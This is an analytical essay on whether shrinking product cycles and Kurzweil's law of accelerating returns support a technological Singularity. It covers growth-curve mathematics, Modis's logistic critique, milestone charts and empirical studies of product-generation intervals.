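# Accelerating product cycles and the accelerating-returns argument for the Singularity

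## What is said to be speeding up, and how speed is measured

The technological Singularity is a predicted point at which technological change becomes too fast or too deep for people to follow. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Chalmers (2010) traces the term to a 1983 opinion article by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. Vinge's 1993 essay and a 2005 book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized it. Kurzweil derives the Singularity from a general law of acceleration. Much of the idea's appeal comes from everyday experience. New products seem to replace old ones sooner, buyers seem to adopt them more quickly, and ideas that once took a generation to catch on now seem to take a year or two. Whether this is evidence for a Singularity depends on what has become faster.

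Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, lists nine meanings of "singularity" and finds three main groups among them. Some writers mean accelerating change in general, some mean a horizon past which nobody can predict, and others mean an "intelligence explosion", the statistician I. J. Good's term for what would happen if machines cleverer than people designed machines cleverer still. A writer can hold one of these views and reject the others, so evidence for accelerating change is not necessarily evidence for an intelligence explosion.

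### Von Neumann's remark and Vinge's eighteen months

The earliest source that most accounts cite is *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by the mathematician Ulam (1958). Ulam recalled a conversation with his friend von Neumann, one of the founders of modern computing, about the "ever accelerating progress of technology and changes in the mode of human life". This progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam summarised the conversation after von Neumann's death and put none of it in quotation marks, so it is unclear which of them chose the word "singularity".

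In the magazine essay *Can we survive technology*, von Neumann (1955) agreed that technological evolution was "still accelerating". He argued, though, that faster transport, communication and industry had mostly not made things take less time, because human reaction times and habits fix most time scales. People had instead used the extra speed to run larger operations, over more of the Earth, in the same time as before. He warned that the Earth was running out of room for this. The reach of these operations could grow ever faster for a century without any interval getting shorter.

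*The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, predicted that ideas should spread ever faster and that even the most radical would quickly become commonplace. Vinge recalled that when he began writing, in the middle 1960s according to Boing Boing's *Vernor Vinge* (2002), it was easy to come up with ideas that took decades to reach general awareness. By 1993 that interval seemed to him more like eighteen months. The figure is his impression of his own trade, and he added at once that the change could "just be me losing my imagination as I get old", though he saw the same effect in other writers.

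He also called it a "symptom". He based his forecast instead on a steady trend in computer hardware, from which he inferred that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive within about thirty years. Once such intelligence drove research, he expected progress to be much faster and to include the creation of still more intelligent entities on a still shorter time scale. For Vinge, this superhuman intelligence is the "essence" of the Singularity, and without it he expected only a glut of technical riches that nobody properly absorbed. In *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, he described a singularity as a place where rules change profoundly, though not necessarily one where anything becomes infinite. In *The Technological Singularity* (2010), he again defined it by creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

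The faster spread of ideas is weak evidence for a coming Singularity because it has several other common causes, such as television and computer networks, which would speed it up whether or not anyone ever built a superhuman machine. A careful measurement showing that ideas spread no faster than in 1965 would be slightly more informative, since Vinge said the spread ought to speed up, but it would not affect his argument from hardware.

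### One product and its intervals

"The pace of change" can refer to different stretches of time, and a hypothetical product makes them easy to separate. Suppose an engineer builds the first working prototype of a machine that cleans household waste water for reuse in year 0, and 60 of every 100 households eventually own the machine. Adoption is measured as a share of that ceiling, so ten percent adoption means 6 households in 100, and ninety percent means 54.

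| Interval | Starts | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention to launch | Prototype works, year 0 | First model on sale, year 8 | 8 years |
| Adoption lag in a second country | Prototype works, year 0 | First sale in that country, year 18 | 18 years |
| Launch to takeoff | First model on sale, year 8 | Sales turn from slow to rapid growth, year 13 | 5 years |
| Generation interval | First model on sale, year 8 | Second model on sale, year 12 | 4 years |
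| Product lifetime | First model on sale, year 8 | Maker withdraws first model, year 14 | 6 years |
| Diffusion from 10% to 90% of the ceiling | Year 15 | Year 30 | 15 years |
| Launch to replacement | First model on sale, year 8 | A different technology takes over the market, year 40 | 32 years |

These lengths can change independently. Suppose the technology that takes over in year 40 is a better machine that has to be installed inside the walls of the house. Regulators want more tests, so twelve years pass between invention and launch instead of eight. Buyers already understand the idea, so sales take off after two years instead of five. The maker brings out a new model every two years, which halves the generation interval. But installation means tearing out plumbing, so most owners wait until they renovate, and the climb from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes twenty-five years instead of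 fifteen. A reader of the maker's catalogues would conclude that the pace of change had doubled, but a survey of homes would show that it had slowed by two fifths.

The generation interval is also a poor guide to owners' behaviour. A maker can launch a model every year while the average household keeps its machine for ten years. The product lifetime can lengthen even as launches come closer together, if the maker keeps selling old models cheaply beside the new ones. A product that only 20 households in 100 will ever want may go quickly from 10% to 90% of that ceiling and still reach fewer homes than a slower product whose ceiling is 95. None of the intervals measures intensity of use, which here would be the litres that each machine cleans in a day, so a household that runs its machine once a month counts as a full adopter in every row of the table.

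### Exponential, superexponential, hyperbolic and logistic growth

Performance grows exponentially when it improves by the same proportion at equal intervals. If each new generation doubles performance and a new generation comes every two years, performance goes 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, and exceeds 1,000 after twenty years, with the tenth doubling taking as long as the first. Shorter intervals do not necessarily mean faster growth. If a maker moves from doubling performance every four years to improving it by 41% every two, new products come twice as often but performance grows at the same rate, because two gains of 41% make one doubling.

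Growth is superexponential when the doubling time shrinks. Whether infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time depends on how the doubling time shrinks. If doublings take 10 years, then 5, then 2.5, then 1.25, each half as long as the one before, the running total is 10, 15, 17.5, 18.75. It approaches 20 but never passes it, because each doubling uses up half of the remaining time. Infinitely many doublings would therefore fit within 20 years of the start, a pattern called hyperbolic growth. Any constant proportional cut also gives a finite total, equal to the first interval divided by the fraction cut each time. For example, intervals that start at 10 years and shrink by a tenth each time add up to 100 years.

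If the intervals are instead 10 years, then a half of 10, a third of 10, a quarter of 10, and so on, they also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so the curve doesn't reach infinity at any date. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Moravec (2003) describes a curve of this type, the double exponential, as vastly fast but without a singularity. Shrinking intervals are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a finite date.

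A logistic curve looks exponential at first and then levels off at a ceiling. Adoption usually has to follow something like it, because ownership can't exceed 100% of households. If the ratio of owners to future owners doubles every ten years, ownership rises from 1% of the ceiling to 2, 4, 7, 14, 24, 39, 56, 72, 84 and 91%. Ownership takes longer and longer to double, though at first the change is too small to notice. Sandberg suggests that knowledge could behave the same way if the number of useful facts in the universe is finite. The Singularity would then be the curve's midpoint, where growth stops accelerating and starts to slow.

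| Growth | Years that successive doublings take | Years for ten doublings | Infinite at a fixed date? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 10, 10, 10, 10 … | 100 | No |
| Superexponential, double exponential type | 10, 5, 3.3, 2.5 … | About 29 | No |
| Hyperbolic | 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 … | Just under 20 | Yes, at year 20 |
| Logistic, starting at 1% of the ceiling | 10.1, 10.3, 10.6, 11.3, 13.0, 19.2, then none | Never | No |

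Much of this fits one equation, dX/dt = g·X^φ, where X is the stock of knowledge, g is a constant, and the exponent φ measures how strongly existing knowledge helps to produce more. Sandberg explains that X grows exponentially if φ equals 1 and reaches infinity in finite time if φ is any higher. Moravec was surprised by how slightly φ needs to exceed 1 for this to happen. If X starts at 1 and g is 1, X becomes infinite at time 1 when φ is 2, at time 10 when φ is 1.1, and at time 100 when φ is 1.01.

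A change in who does the research might push the exponent up. In an earlier sketch, *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (1999) supposed that each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. If a constant number of people add to knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add to it at a rate proportional to their own speed, growth becomes hyperbolic. He thought his starting assumption "surely too optimistic", since much new knowledge makes older knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect, but he found that considerably weaker versions still ended in a singularity. He also noted that the hyperbolic curve might look exponential before it reached the singularity, so a few roughly measured doublings will seldom show which curve growth is following.

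Chalmers presents the best-known version of the halving series, which he credits to the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In this version, computing speed doubles with every two years of design work. Once machines as capable as people take over the design work, the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one because the designers run twice as fast, the next takes six months, and the whole series ends within four years. He calls this a speed explosion and distinguishes it from the intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other. He adds that physical limits would keep speed from becoming infinite, but might stop the series only at speeds far beyond human ones.

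The argument from product cycles to a Singularity therefore depends on the interval between generations shrinking, not just on rapid improvement. Exponential growth does not single out a date, because each decade multiplies performance by the same factor. Someone who can keep up with a new generation every two years can, as far as timing goes, keep up forever. In the halving series, however, the eleventh interval lasts less than four days. Long before anything became infinite, generations would arrive faster than a person could learn to use them, which is close to what "too fast to follow" means. A record of intervals that keep shrinking by the same proportion would support that conclusion for as long as the shrinking lasted, but a steep chart of chip performance with a constant doubling time does not.

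In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to 24 estimates of world population covering nearly two thousand years. On that curve the doubling time is always roughly half the time left until population becomes infinite. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, gives doubling times of about 30 years in 1960, five years by 2016 and six months by the end of 2025, with population reaching infinity on 13 November 2026. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, chosen because it was von Foerster's birthday, and that the real margin was five and a half years either way. When the day came, a little over 8 billion people were alive. The forecast was wrong even allowing for the margin, because population had begun to fall away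 from the curve by about 1993. Cohen says this happened because von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children.

The failure is instructive because the fit was so good for so long, including some thirty years after publication. A hyperbola can describe the past accurately and still depend on behaviour that people can change. Sandberg draws a milder lesson about such models in general, which is that they shouldn't be expected to hold for ever, and that an approaching infinity may mark the point where another process takes over. In this case, population growth slowed.

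### Composition effects and truncation

Even when the right interval is measured, its average can shrink without any product changing faster, because the sample has come to include more products with short cycles. This is called a composition effect. Suppose a researcher averages the generation intervals of ten makes of boiler in 1990 and gets ten years. In 2020 the same boilers still change every ten years, but the sample now also includes ten makes of phone that change every year, so the average drops to five and a half years.

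Truncation comes from counting only what has already finished. Suppose new ideas always divided into three equal groups, which took one year, five years and twenty years to become common. An observer in 1993 would find an average of almost nine years for the ideas of 1965, all of which had had time to become common. For the ideas of 1990, the same observer would find an average of one year, because only the fastest third had become common. A fair comparison would use the share of each year's ideas that became common within three years, which is a third in both cases. Vinge's contrast between decades and eighteen months could be distorted in the same way. In 1993 he could remember slow ideas from the 1960s, but he could not yet have recognized an idea from 1990 as one that would take twenty years.

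## Kurzweil's accelerating-returns argument, premise by premise

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, argued that the intervals between major advances have been shrinking since life began and will go on shrinking throughout this century. The essay moves between history, graphs and algebra, but the argument comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Each stage of technology supplies better tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. Kurzweil regards technology as a continuation of biological evolution, which he thinks sped up for the same reason.
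2. As a technology becomes more cost-effective, people put more resources into it, so the growth rate itself grows.
3. Every method, or "paradigm", eventually runs out of room for improvement. Another then replaces it, and growth continues.
4. The paradigm shift rate, his name for the overall rate of technical progress, doubles about every ten years.
5. The twenty-first century will therefore bring about 20,000 years of progress, measured at the rate of the year 2000.

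Kurzweil expects the Singularity to look like a rupture in human history, at least to people with unenhanced brains, but he sees no mathematical discontinuity and holds that growth rates will stay finite. In *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, a reply to the writer Kevin Kelly, Kurzweil (2006) explained that his metaphor was the event horizon of a black hole, which is hard to see past, and that "discussions of infinity are not relevant".

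### The equations

The model in the essay starts with two quantities. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to design and build computers. Kurzweil assumes that power is proportional to knowledge, and that computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power:

V = C₁ · W

dW/dt = C₂ · V

Substituting for V gives dW/dt = C₁C₂ · W. Knowledge grows in proportion to itself, so knowledge and computing power both grow exponentially. If C₁C₂ is 0.1 per year, their doubling time stays constant at 6.9 years.

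Kurzweil then adds N, the amount that people spend on computation, and assumes that it grows exponentially at a rate of its own, r:

N = e^(rt)

dW/dt = C₂ · N · V = C₁C₂ · N · W

The growth rate of knowledge is now C₁C₂ · N, which rises exponentially because N does. The solution is W = W₀ · exp[(C₁C₂/r)(e^(rt) − 1)], a double exponential. If spending doubles every ten years and C₁C₂ is again 0.1, the doubling time of knowledge falls from 6.9 years at the start to 3.5 after one decade and 1.7 after two. So in this model, better tools alone give ordinary exponential growth, and all the extra acceleration comes from rising spending.

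Kurzweil's essay mislabels its printed solution, V = Ca · (Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), as a double exponential. Raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so the formula reduces to a constant raised to t², and its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year rather than a fixed proportion. This slip does not damage the argument, because his assumptions do lead to a double exponential, and the curve he fits to twentieth-century computers is one. The fitted curve is more of a problem for him, because its growth rate multiplies by 3.4 over a century and so doubles only about every 57 years. Neither the equations nor this fit yields a doubling every ten years, so that premise needs separate evidence.

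Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and he calls this conservative because separate innovations usually multiply one another's effects. The assumption also keeps his growth rates finite. Moravec's model, in which additions to knowledge multiply computing power, reaches infinity at a fixed date. If power rose only with the square root of knowledge, by contrast, knowledge would grow roughly as the square of time, and each doubling would take longer than the one before.

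### What 20,000 years of progress means

The figure of 20,000 years comes from the ten-year doubling alone. If the world makes one year of progress per calendar year in 2000, counting each decade at its final rate reproduces Kurzweil's numbers. The century then has ten years at a rate of 2, ten at 4, and so on up to ten at 1,024, which adds up to 20,460 years of progress. The first 25 calendar years account for 20 + 40 + 40 = 100 of these, which matches his remark that a century's worth of progress will take only 25 years.

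This method applies the 2010 rate of progress to the whole decade beginning in 2000. If the rate instead rises smoothly, progress after T years is (10/ln 2)(2^(T/10) − 1), which gives lower totals.

| Period | Decades counted at their closing rate | Smooth doubling | Kurzweil's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twentieth century | 20 years | 14 years | 25 years in 2001, later 20 |
| 2000 to 2025 | 100 years | 67 years | 100 years |
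| Twenty-first century | 20,460 years | About 14,800 years | About 20,000 years |

The discrepancy hardly matters, since 14,800 years of progress in a century would still be enough for the argument. The doubling time matters far more. If the rate of progress doubled every twenty years instead of every ten, the century would produce roughly 900 years of progress.

Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, also predicted that the world would repeat the twentieth century's twenty years of progress by 2014, and then again in seven years. Bess, in *Ray Kurzweil and the Singularity*, reads this as a process that keeps doubling in ever shorter times, and argues that it soon becomes absurd. If each interval were half the one before, the intervals of 14, 7, 3.5 and so on would add up to 28 years and end in 2028. But if the rate of progress doubles every ten calendar years, successive twenty-year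 portions of progress take about 12.5, 6.6, 4.5, 3.4 and 2.8 years. These intervals shrink roughly like 1, ½, ⅓, ¼, so their sum has no limit, and Kurzweil is consistent when he denies that growth becomes infinite.

A "year of progress" is harder to define. Suppose the computing power that a dollar buys doubled every year throughout the century. If we count calculations per second, the century would add about 10³⁰ times as many as the year 2000 did, or 10³⁰ years of progress. The same growth amounts to exactly 100 years of progress if we count doublings, because each year brought one. Kurzweil's total of 20,000 lies between these and needs a third unit, which he does not define. He instead offers comparisons, such as his claim that the nineteenth century saw more technological change than the nine centuries before it. Even if historians agreed, a ranking of periods would not show that one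 century held a thousand times as much progress as another.

The most natural unit of progress is probably the paradigm shift. In 2001 Kurzweil thought a shift took "only a few years". If that means five, 20,000 years of progress is 4,000 paradigm shifts, and by 2100 each would last less than two days. He agrees that unenhanced people could not think fast enough for this, but he expects scientists with mostly nonbiological brains to do the work. Once these scientists think a million times faster, he argues, they will make a century of progress in an hour. The later decades of his forecast therefore assume greater-than-human intelligence, which is where Vinge's forecast begins. Past acceleration could still be a reason to expect such intelligence, but it cannot support the forecast to 2100 unless that intelligence arrives.

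### Better tools, more money and the analogy with evolution

The idea that technology helps to build technology has a good deal of truth in it. *Kurzweil's Law (aka Law of Accelerating Returns)* (Kurzweil, 2004) points out that engineers designed the first computers on paper and assembled them by hand, whereas their successors used computers to work out many details of the next design. Kurzweil sees the same process in biology. DNA gave evolution a way to record its results, and the body plans of the Cambrian explosion, a burst of new animal forms, made it easier to evolve organs such as the brain. The first steps took billions of years, the Cambrian ones tens of millions, and *Homo sapiens* only hundreds of thousands.

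Kurzweil argues that "order" grows in both cases, by which he means information that fits a purpose, which in evolution is survival. But an animal that already survives well has no need to change quickly, and some lineages have kept much the same form for hundreds of millions of years. Kurzweil's sequence follows only the lineage that led to humans. The analogy also can't establish a rate. Even if every evolutionary process accelerates, a step from billions of years to millions does not imply that technical progress in the year 2000 doubles every ten years.

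A more direct objection is that better tools may meet harder problems. Engineers with computers can do more than engineers with paper, but they also have more complicated chips to design. Kurzweil's model allows for this only if knowledge still grows in proportion to itself once both effects are counted. He can reply that computing power has grown exponentially for a century, so harder problems have evidently not yet outweighed better tools. That is a fair reply for computing, though part of the growth came from increased spending, and it does not apply to fields without such a record.

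Kurzweil describes the resources behind an evolutionary process as "relatively unbounded" and names two: the order that the process has already created, and the variety of its surroundings, including human ingenuity and changing markets. But the N in his equations is expenditure, which is neither of these and cannot outgrow the economy forever. Suppose spending on computation starts at 1% of the economy and grows by 15% a year while the economy grows by 3%. It would take up the whole economy in about 42 years. After that, N could grow only as fast as the economy. The double exponential would then continue only if the technology made the economy grow faster, which is part of what the argument is meant to show.

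### When a method runs out

Kurzweil accepts that no single method improves forever. Each follows an S-curve, like the logistic curve. He argues that overall growth continues because investors start to fund a replacement before the old method is exhausted. In the 1950s engineers shrank vacuum tubes until they could not make them any smaller and still maintain the vacuum. By then transistors already had a market in portable radios. In 2001 Kurzweil expected flat chips to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits to be the next method.

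By Kurzweil's count, replacements have turned up at least four times in computing, but that history does not show that another must. A better switch may not be physically possible when engineers need one, and a market can pay for the search without guaranteeing that it succeeds. Kurzweil accepted part of this in his reply to Kelly, where he wrote that anyone extending an exponential has to check that new paradigms are available and will not saturate. That is sensible, but it turns the law into a series of separate engineering forecasts, each of which could fail.

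The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole series must level off too. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that successive small S-curves fit inside a larger one. For instance, scientists discovered the stable chemical elements in four waves over three centuries, and together the waves trace a single S-curve.

Modis interprets shrinking product cycles quite differently from Kurzweil. In Modis's model, the small S-curves are longest around the middle of the large one and get shorter as it nears its ceiling. If the model is right, a worker on a computer manufacturer's loading dock who notices that the names on the boxes change three times as often as they used to could infer that the underlying technology is about 87% exhausted. Makers might also rename their products more often because competition has become fiercer. Even so, the model shows that shorter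 cycles are compatible with a coming slowdown.

Modis is less convincing when he estimates where the ceiling is. He argues that by the time growth seriously affects society, it must already have reached at least about 7% of its ceiling, and so has at most a 14-fold increase left. In 2005 Kurzweil thought information technology was just reaching this stage, the "knee" of the curve. By his later count, a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power in 2024 as it had in 2005. The early part of a logistic curve can also be a poor guide to its ceiling. Modis fitted one such curve to two thousand years of world population figures and got a ceiling of 1,750 billion people, with an uncertainty of up to 75%. His fit to the figures since 1950 levels off near 9 billion.

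### The complexity brake

In 2011 Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves argued that Kurzweil had overlooked an obstacle that more computing power would not remove. In the passage Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, they observe that as scientists study natural systems more deeply, they need increasingly specialized knowledge and more complicated theories. Allen and Greaves call this the complexity brake. They thought it would slow brain research most, because evolution has shaped every structure in the brain for a particular task, whereas a computer contains billions of identical transistors.

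AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* lays out the rest of the case against a near Singularity in steps. Human-level AI needs software as well as hardware. The software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building an equivalent from scratch. Science would have to speed up enormously to gain the necessary understanding by 2045.

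In *Kurzweil responds*, Kurzweil (2011) complained that Allen and Greaves had cited only his 2001 essay and had not dealt with the arguments in his 2005 book. One of those arguments, which he had already summarized for Kelly, bears on the brake. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which he calculated holds only 30 to 100 million bytes after compressing the repetition. He concluded that the brain's design must be about a billion times simpler than the brain itself. He expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years.

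This answers the suggestion that every detail of the brain needs its own explanation, but it does not show that an explanation of the brain is easy to find. A short computer program can produce output from which nobody can work out the program, and the genome's instructions produce a mind only with a body and years of experience. Scientists could know the complete genome and still take a long time to understand the brain.

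The dispute now matters somewhat less for AI, because engineers have made the most progress by building from scratch. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data and got systems that write essays and computer code, without first having a theory of how people do it. Allen and Greaves's brake on brain science may be as strong as they thought, but it did not stop this progress. The engineers also did not need the reverse engineering of the brain that Kurzweil had offered as proof that the software was within reach. The brake remains a serious objection to the broader claim that all of science speeds up, since researchers in most fields have to understand what they study.

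### Whether paradigm shifts come faster

Almost everything in the forecast depends on the rate of paradigm shift doubling every ten years, and the evidence for that is thin. In his Edge talk *The Intelligent Universe*, Kurzweil conceded that this rate is "harder to measure" than computing power, though he thought the trend was strong enough to hold despite disputes about details.

Kurzweil uses "paradigm shift" for several intervals. Sometimes he means the time between one basic method and the next, as when transistors replaced tubes. In 2004 he meant the time a new technology takes to spread, and contrasted the printing press, which took about a century, with mobile phones, which took a few years. The rate at which new methods replace old ones and the rate at which technologies spread need not have the same doubling time.

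The computing record that Kurzweil relies on elsewhere suggests that paradigm shifts are becoming rarer, not more frequent. He counts five computing paradigms, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits. The first four fit into the 68 years between the 1890 American census and the arrival of the integrated circuit in about 1958, an average of 17 years each. He expected the integrated circuit to last about sixty years. Five paradigms are a small sample. Computers did improve faster in the integrated-circuit era than before it, but that only shows that performance can accelerate while paradigm shifts become rarer.

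The longer history does not give a halving time of ten years either. Kurzweil says a paradigm shift took a century or two in the year 1000 and takes a few years now. A fall from 150 years to five is about five halvings in a thousand years, or one every two centuries. He adds that the acceleration is accelerating, so the halving time could have fallen to ten years by 2000. In that case the ten-year figure describes only the last few decades, and he has to assume that it will hold for the next hundred years.

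### The milestone charts

The best-known evidence for the premise is a set of charts in the 2005 book. Each dot marks a milestone, such as the first cells, agriculture or the computer. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the milestone happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic. The dots fall close to a straight line from the origin of life to the present.

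The line reflects a pattern in Modis's data, which Kurzweil also used. The wait for the next milestone is repeatedly about half the time from the current one to 2000, the year Modis took as the present. Modis dates the first multicellular life to 1,000 million years ago, and the next milestone came 570 million years later. He puts the wheel and writing 4,907 years before 2000, with 2,470 years until the next milestone, and modern physics 100 years before 2000, with 50 years until the next. This is the halving series again, and it reaches infinity in 2000.

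That is suspicious, because fading memory would produce the same pattern, even if one important event happened every year and the pace never changed. Suppose someone compiling a list includes an event from n years ago with probability 1/n, since older events seem less distinct. The list will contain about 2.3 events from 10 to 100 years ago and about 2.3 from 100 to 1,000 years ago, although the second period is ten times as long. On logarithmic axes the events will scatter around a straight line, and they will seem to crowd towards the present in whatever year the person makes the list.

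Modis raises this objection against his own work. Someone once told him he should have included Facebook because it was "just as important as the Internet". He wondered whether Thomas Edison would have agreed, and whether anyone would remember Facebook in a thousand years. He concludes that fading memory would be enough to explain the exponential pattern without any acceleration.

Kurzweil responds that the pattern does not depend on his choice of events. He combined fifteen lists from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan, and found the same trend, though the trend line was thicker because the lists disagree about dates. This answers the charge that he picked events to suit his theory well, but it does little to address the problem of memory. Averaging the lists removes errors that differ between them, but it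 keeps any tendency the compilers share, and they all looked back from roughly the same present.

In addition, only twelve of the fifteen lists were independent, according to Modis, who collected them. He filled in the dates for one list, which had arrived without them, and another consisted of his own guesses. Only Sagan's list gave dates across the whole range. Specialists in particular periods compiled most of the others, and one was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

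Still, a century now surely brings more new technology than a century of the Stone Age did, and faulty memory can't explain all of that difference. But the charts can't separate real acceleration from apparent acceleration, so they can't show how fast progress is accelerating. They also can't be used to forecast. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line beyond the present, and Kurzweil told Kelly that this was "utterly invalid". A logarithmic scale of years ago runs from 100 to 10 to 1 to 0.1 and never reaches zero, so it has no place for future dates. Kurzweil would extend only a chart with an ordinary time axis, and referred Kelly to the one in his book, which shows how long successive inventions took to reach mass use.

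### Modis's logistic forecast

In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) used the milestones to argue for a slowdown. He grouped 302 entries into 28 milestones and assumed that all were equally important. He defined a milestone's importance as the change it brings multiplied by the time until the next one, so the change is inversely proportional to that time. He fitted both an exponential and the hump-shaped curve of a logistic process's growth rate to the resulting values. The 2012 paper gives the dates that each curve implies for the next five milestones.

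| Milestone | Exponential fit | Logistic fit |
|---|---|---|
| 29 | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30 | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31 | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32 | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33 | 2021 | 2515 |

The "exponential" curve here is exponential in the milestone's number but hyperbolic in calendar time, because each wait is about 47% of the one before. On this curve, milestones would arrive every six days by 2022, and change would become infinite less than a year later. This is a stronger prediction than Kurzweil's, and it failed. Modis preferred the logistic curve because it fitted slightly better and suited the last data point, though he called these "weak arguments". He relied more on the forecasts, since by 2012 he saw no candidate for the milestone due in 2009. In his later update of *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he again found no candidates for the milestones whose dates had passed.

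Modis himself decides what counts as a milestone. Someone who wanted one for 2009 could easily have chosen smartphones, which spread from 2007 onwards and which much of humanity now carries all day. His dates change too. The 2012 list puts the emergence of *Homo sapiens* 555,000 years ago, well before the domestication of fire. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) reverses the order, with fire at 700,000 years ago and *Homo sapiens* at 300,000.

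The 2026 paper reduces human history to 14 milestones, the last being AI in 2023. That date is ten years earlier than the old logistic forecast and fourteen years later than the exponential one, so it fits the logistic curve slightly better. Modis now expects the next milestone in about 2050. It is likely to be a cluster that includes bioengineering, neuroscience, nanotechnology and quantum computing. He thinks it will bring less change than AI and that the pace of change will decline from there.

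The new curve matches the data closely, but it fits only the first thirteen milestones and peaks at 13.7. Every point used in the fit comes before the peak, so the decline is an extrapolation. The method also assumes that all milestones are equally important, so it can't test whether AI could turn out to be far more important than the printing press or the steam engine, as supporters of the Singularity think. Modis has good reason to reject an endless exponential, but his data do not show that the turning point is now.

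### The 2024 version

In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil keeps the law of accelerating returns and the date of 2045, and still insists that rates of change will not become infinite. He also still expects new technologies to take over when transistors reach their physical limits. He now defines the Singularity more specifically, as the point at which people extend their brains with artificial neurons in the cloud and become millions of times more intelligent.

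Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns has become narrower. In 2001 he applied it "to all of technology, indeed to any true evolutionary process". In the introduction to his 2024 book, he applies it to information technologies such as computing, which he says get exponentially cheaper because each advance makes the next one easier to design. His claim about the main graph has also become weaker. In 2001 he stressed that computing power per dollar curved upwards even on a logarithmic scale, which was his evidence for double-exponential growth. In 2024 he describes the trend as a roughly straight line on that scale, which is ordinary exponential growth.

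The narrower law is easier to defend because it concerns something measurable and does not depend on lists of milestones, but it supports less of the original conclusion. Steadily cheaper computing might well lead to machines that outthink people. It does not by itself mean that new technologies replace old ones at ever shorter intervals, and supporting that claim requires evidence about the intervals themselves.

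## The time between product generations

Whether products replace one another faster depends heavily on what counts as one product. For personal computers, "one product" could mean at least four things. The product category is the personal computer itself, on sale since the mid-1970s. A technology generation is a group of products that share a basic technology and clearly improve on the previous group, such as computers with 16-bit processors, which handle data in pieces twice as large as 8-bit processors do. A model is a technical design that several firms may sell, such as a computer with Intel's 80286 processor. A brand model is one firm's version of that design, such as the IBM PC AT.

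Brand models, technological generations and product categories have different lifetimes. IBM sold the PC AT for about three years, from 1984 to 1987, but other firms went on selling 80286 machines into the early 1990s. The 16-bit generation lasted longer still, and the personal computer as a category has lasted half a century. Someone who complains that computers become obsolete every three years is probably thinking of brand models, whose turnover is a poor measure of how often the underlying technology changes.

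### Desktop computers from 1974 to 1992

In 1998 Barry Bayus, a marketing scientist at the University of North Carolina, tested the belief that product life cycles were getting shorter. He chose desktop computers, where the belief seemed most likely to be true. *PC Product Lives Getting Shorter?* (1998), a summary from INFORMS, the society that published his paper, describes a database of annual sales covering about 600 manufacturers and 2,800 brand models between 1974 and 1992. Bayus measured a product's lifetime from its introduction to its withdrawal.

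Many models were still on sale when the records ended, so their lifetimes were unknown. Leaving them out would have made recent lifetimes look too short, because the only recent models counted would have been those that makers withdrew quickly. The same truncation problem may have affected Vinge's impression of ideas.

Failure-time analysis, which medical researchers use to study survival, avoids this. For each age, the analyst calculates what share of the models that reached that age disappeared within the next year. A two-year-old model that is still on sale counts as a survivor for two years and then drops out of the calculation. If makers withdraw a fifth of their remaining models at the end of every year, the share is a fifth at every age for both old and new models, which correctly shows that the rate of withdrawal hasn't changed.

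Bayus found no general shortening of product cycles. Sales of 8-bit computers peaked 11 years after their introduction and sales of 16-bit computers after 14 years, while sales of 32-bit computers had not peaked by 1992. Intel kept releasing new microprocessors about every three years. Bayus also found no systematic reduction in the lifetimes of successive brand models from 20 leading manufacturers.

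The average product lifetime across the whole industry did fall, however, because the mix of firms changed. Firms that entered late usually started with products that used existing technology, and these products did not last as long as those of established firms.

Buyers could also have mistaken a growing number of makers for shorter product cycles. If ten makers each launch a model every three years, a new model appears about every sixteen weeks. With a hundred such makers, one appears about every eleven days. Bayus told INFORMS that buyers faced more options and more confusion, although product lifetimes had not shortened.

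Bayus's evidence on brand models is stronger than his evidence on technology generations, because only two of those generations had reached peak sales. Time to peak sales also depends on how the market grows. The 16-bit machines may have taken longer to peak partly because computers were spreading to millions of new buyers. Bayus thought his results would still hold in 1998, but his data ended in 1992, before most households had an internet connection.

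### Thirty-nine generations in twelve markets

In 2010 three marketing researchers published a much wider comparison of 39 technology generations in 12 markets. They too found no sign that new generations were generally launching closer together, although they noted that many researchers and managers believed they were.

| Interval between launches | Markets |
|---|---|
| Became longer | Television, video game consoles, personal computers, rigid disk drives, steelmaking |
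| Followed no consistent pattern | IBM general-purpose computers, tyre cord |
| Impossible to compare, with only two generations | Audio systems, flexible disk drives, home entertainment, oil cracking, optical disk drives |

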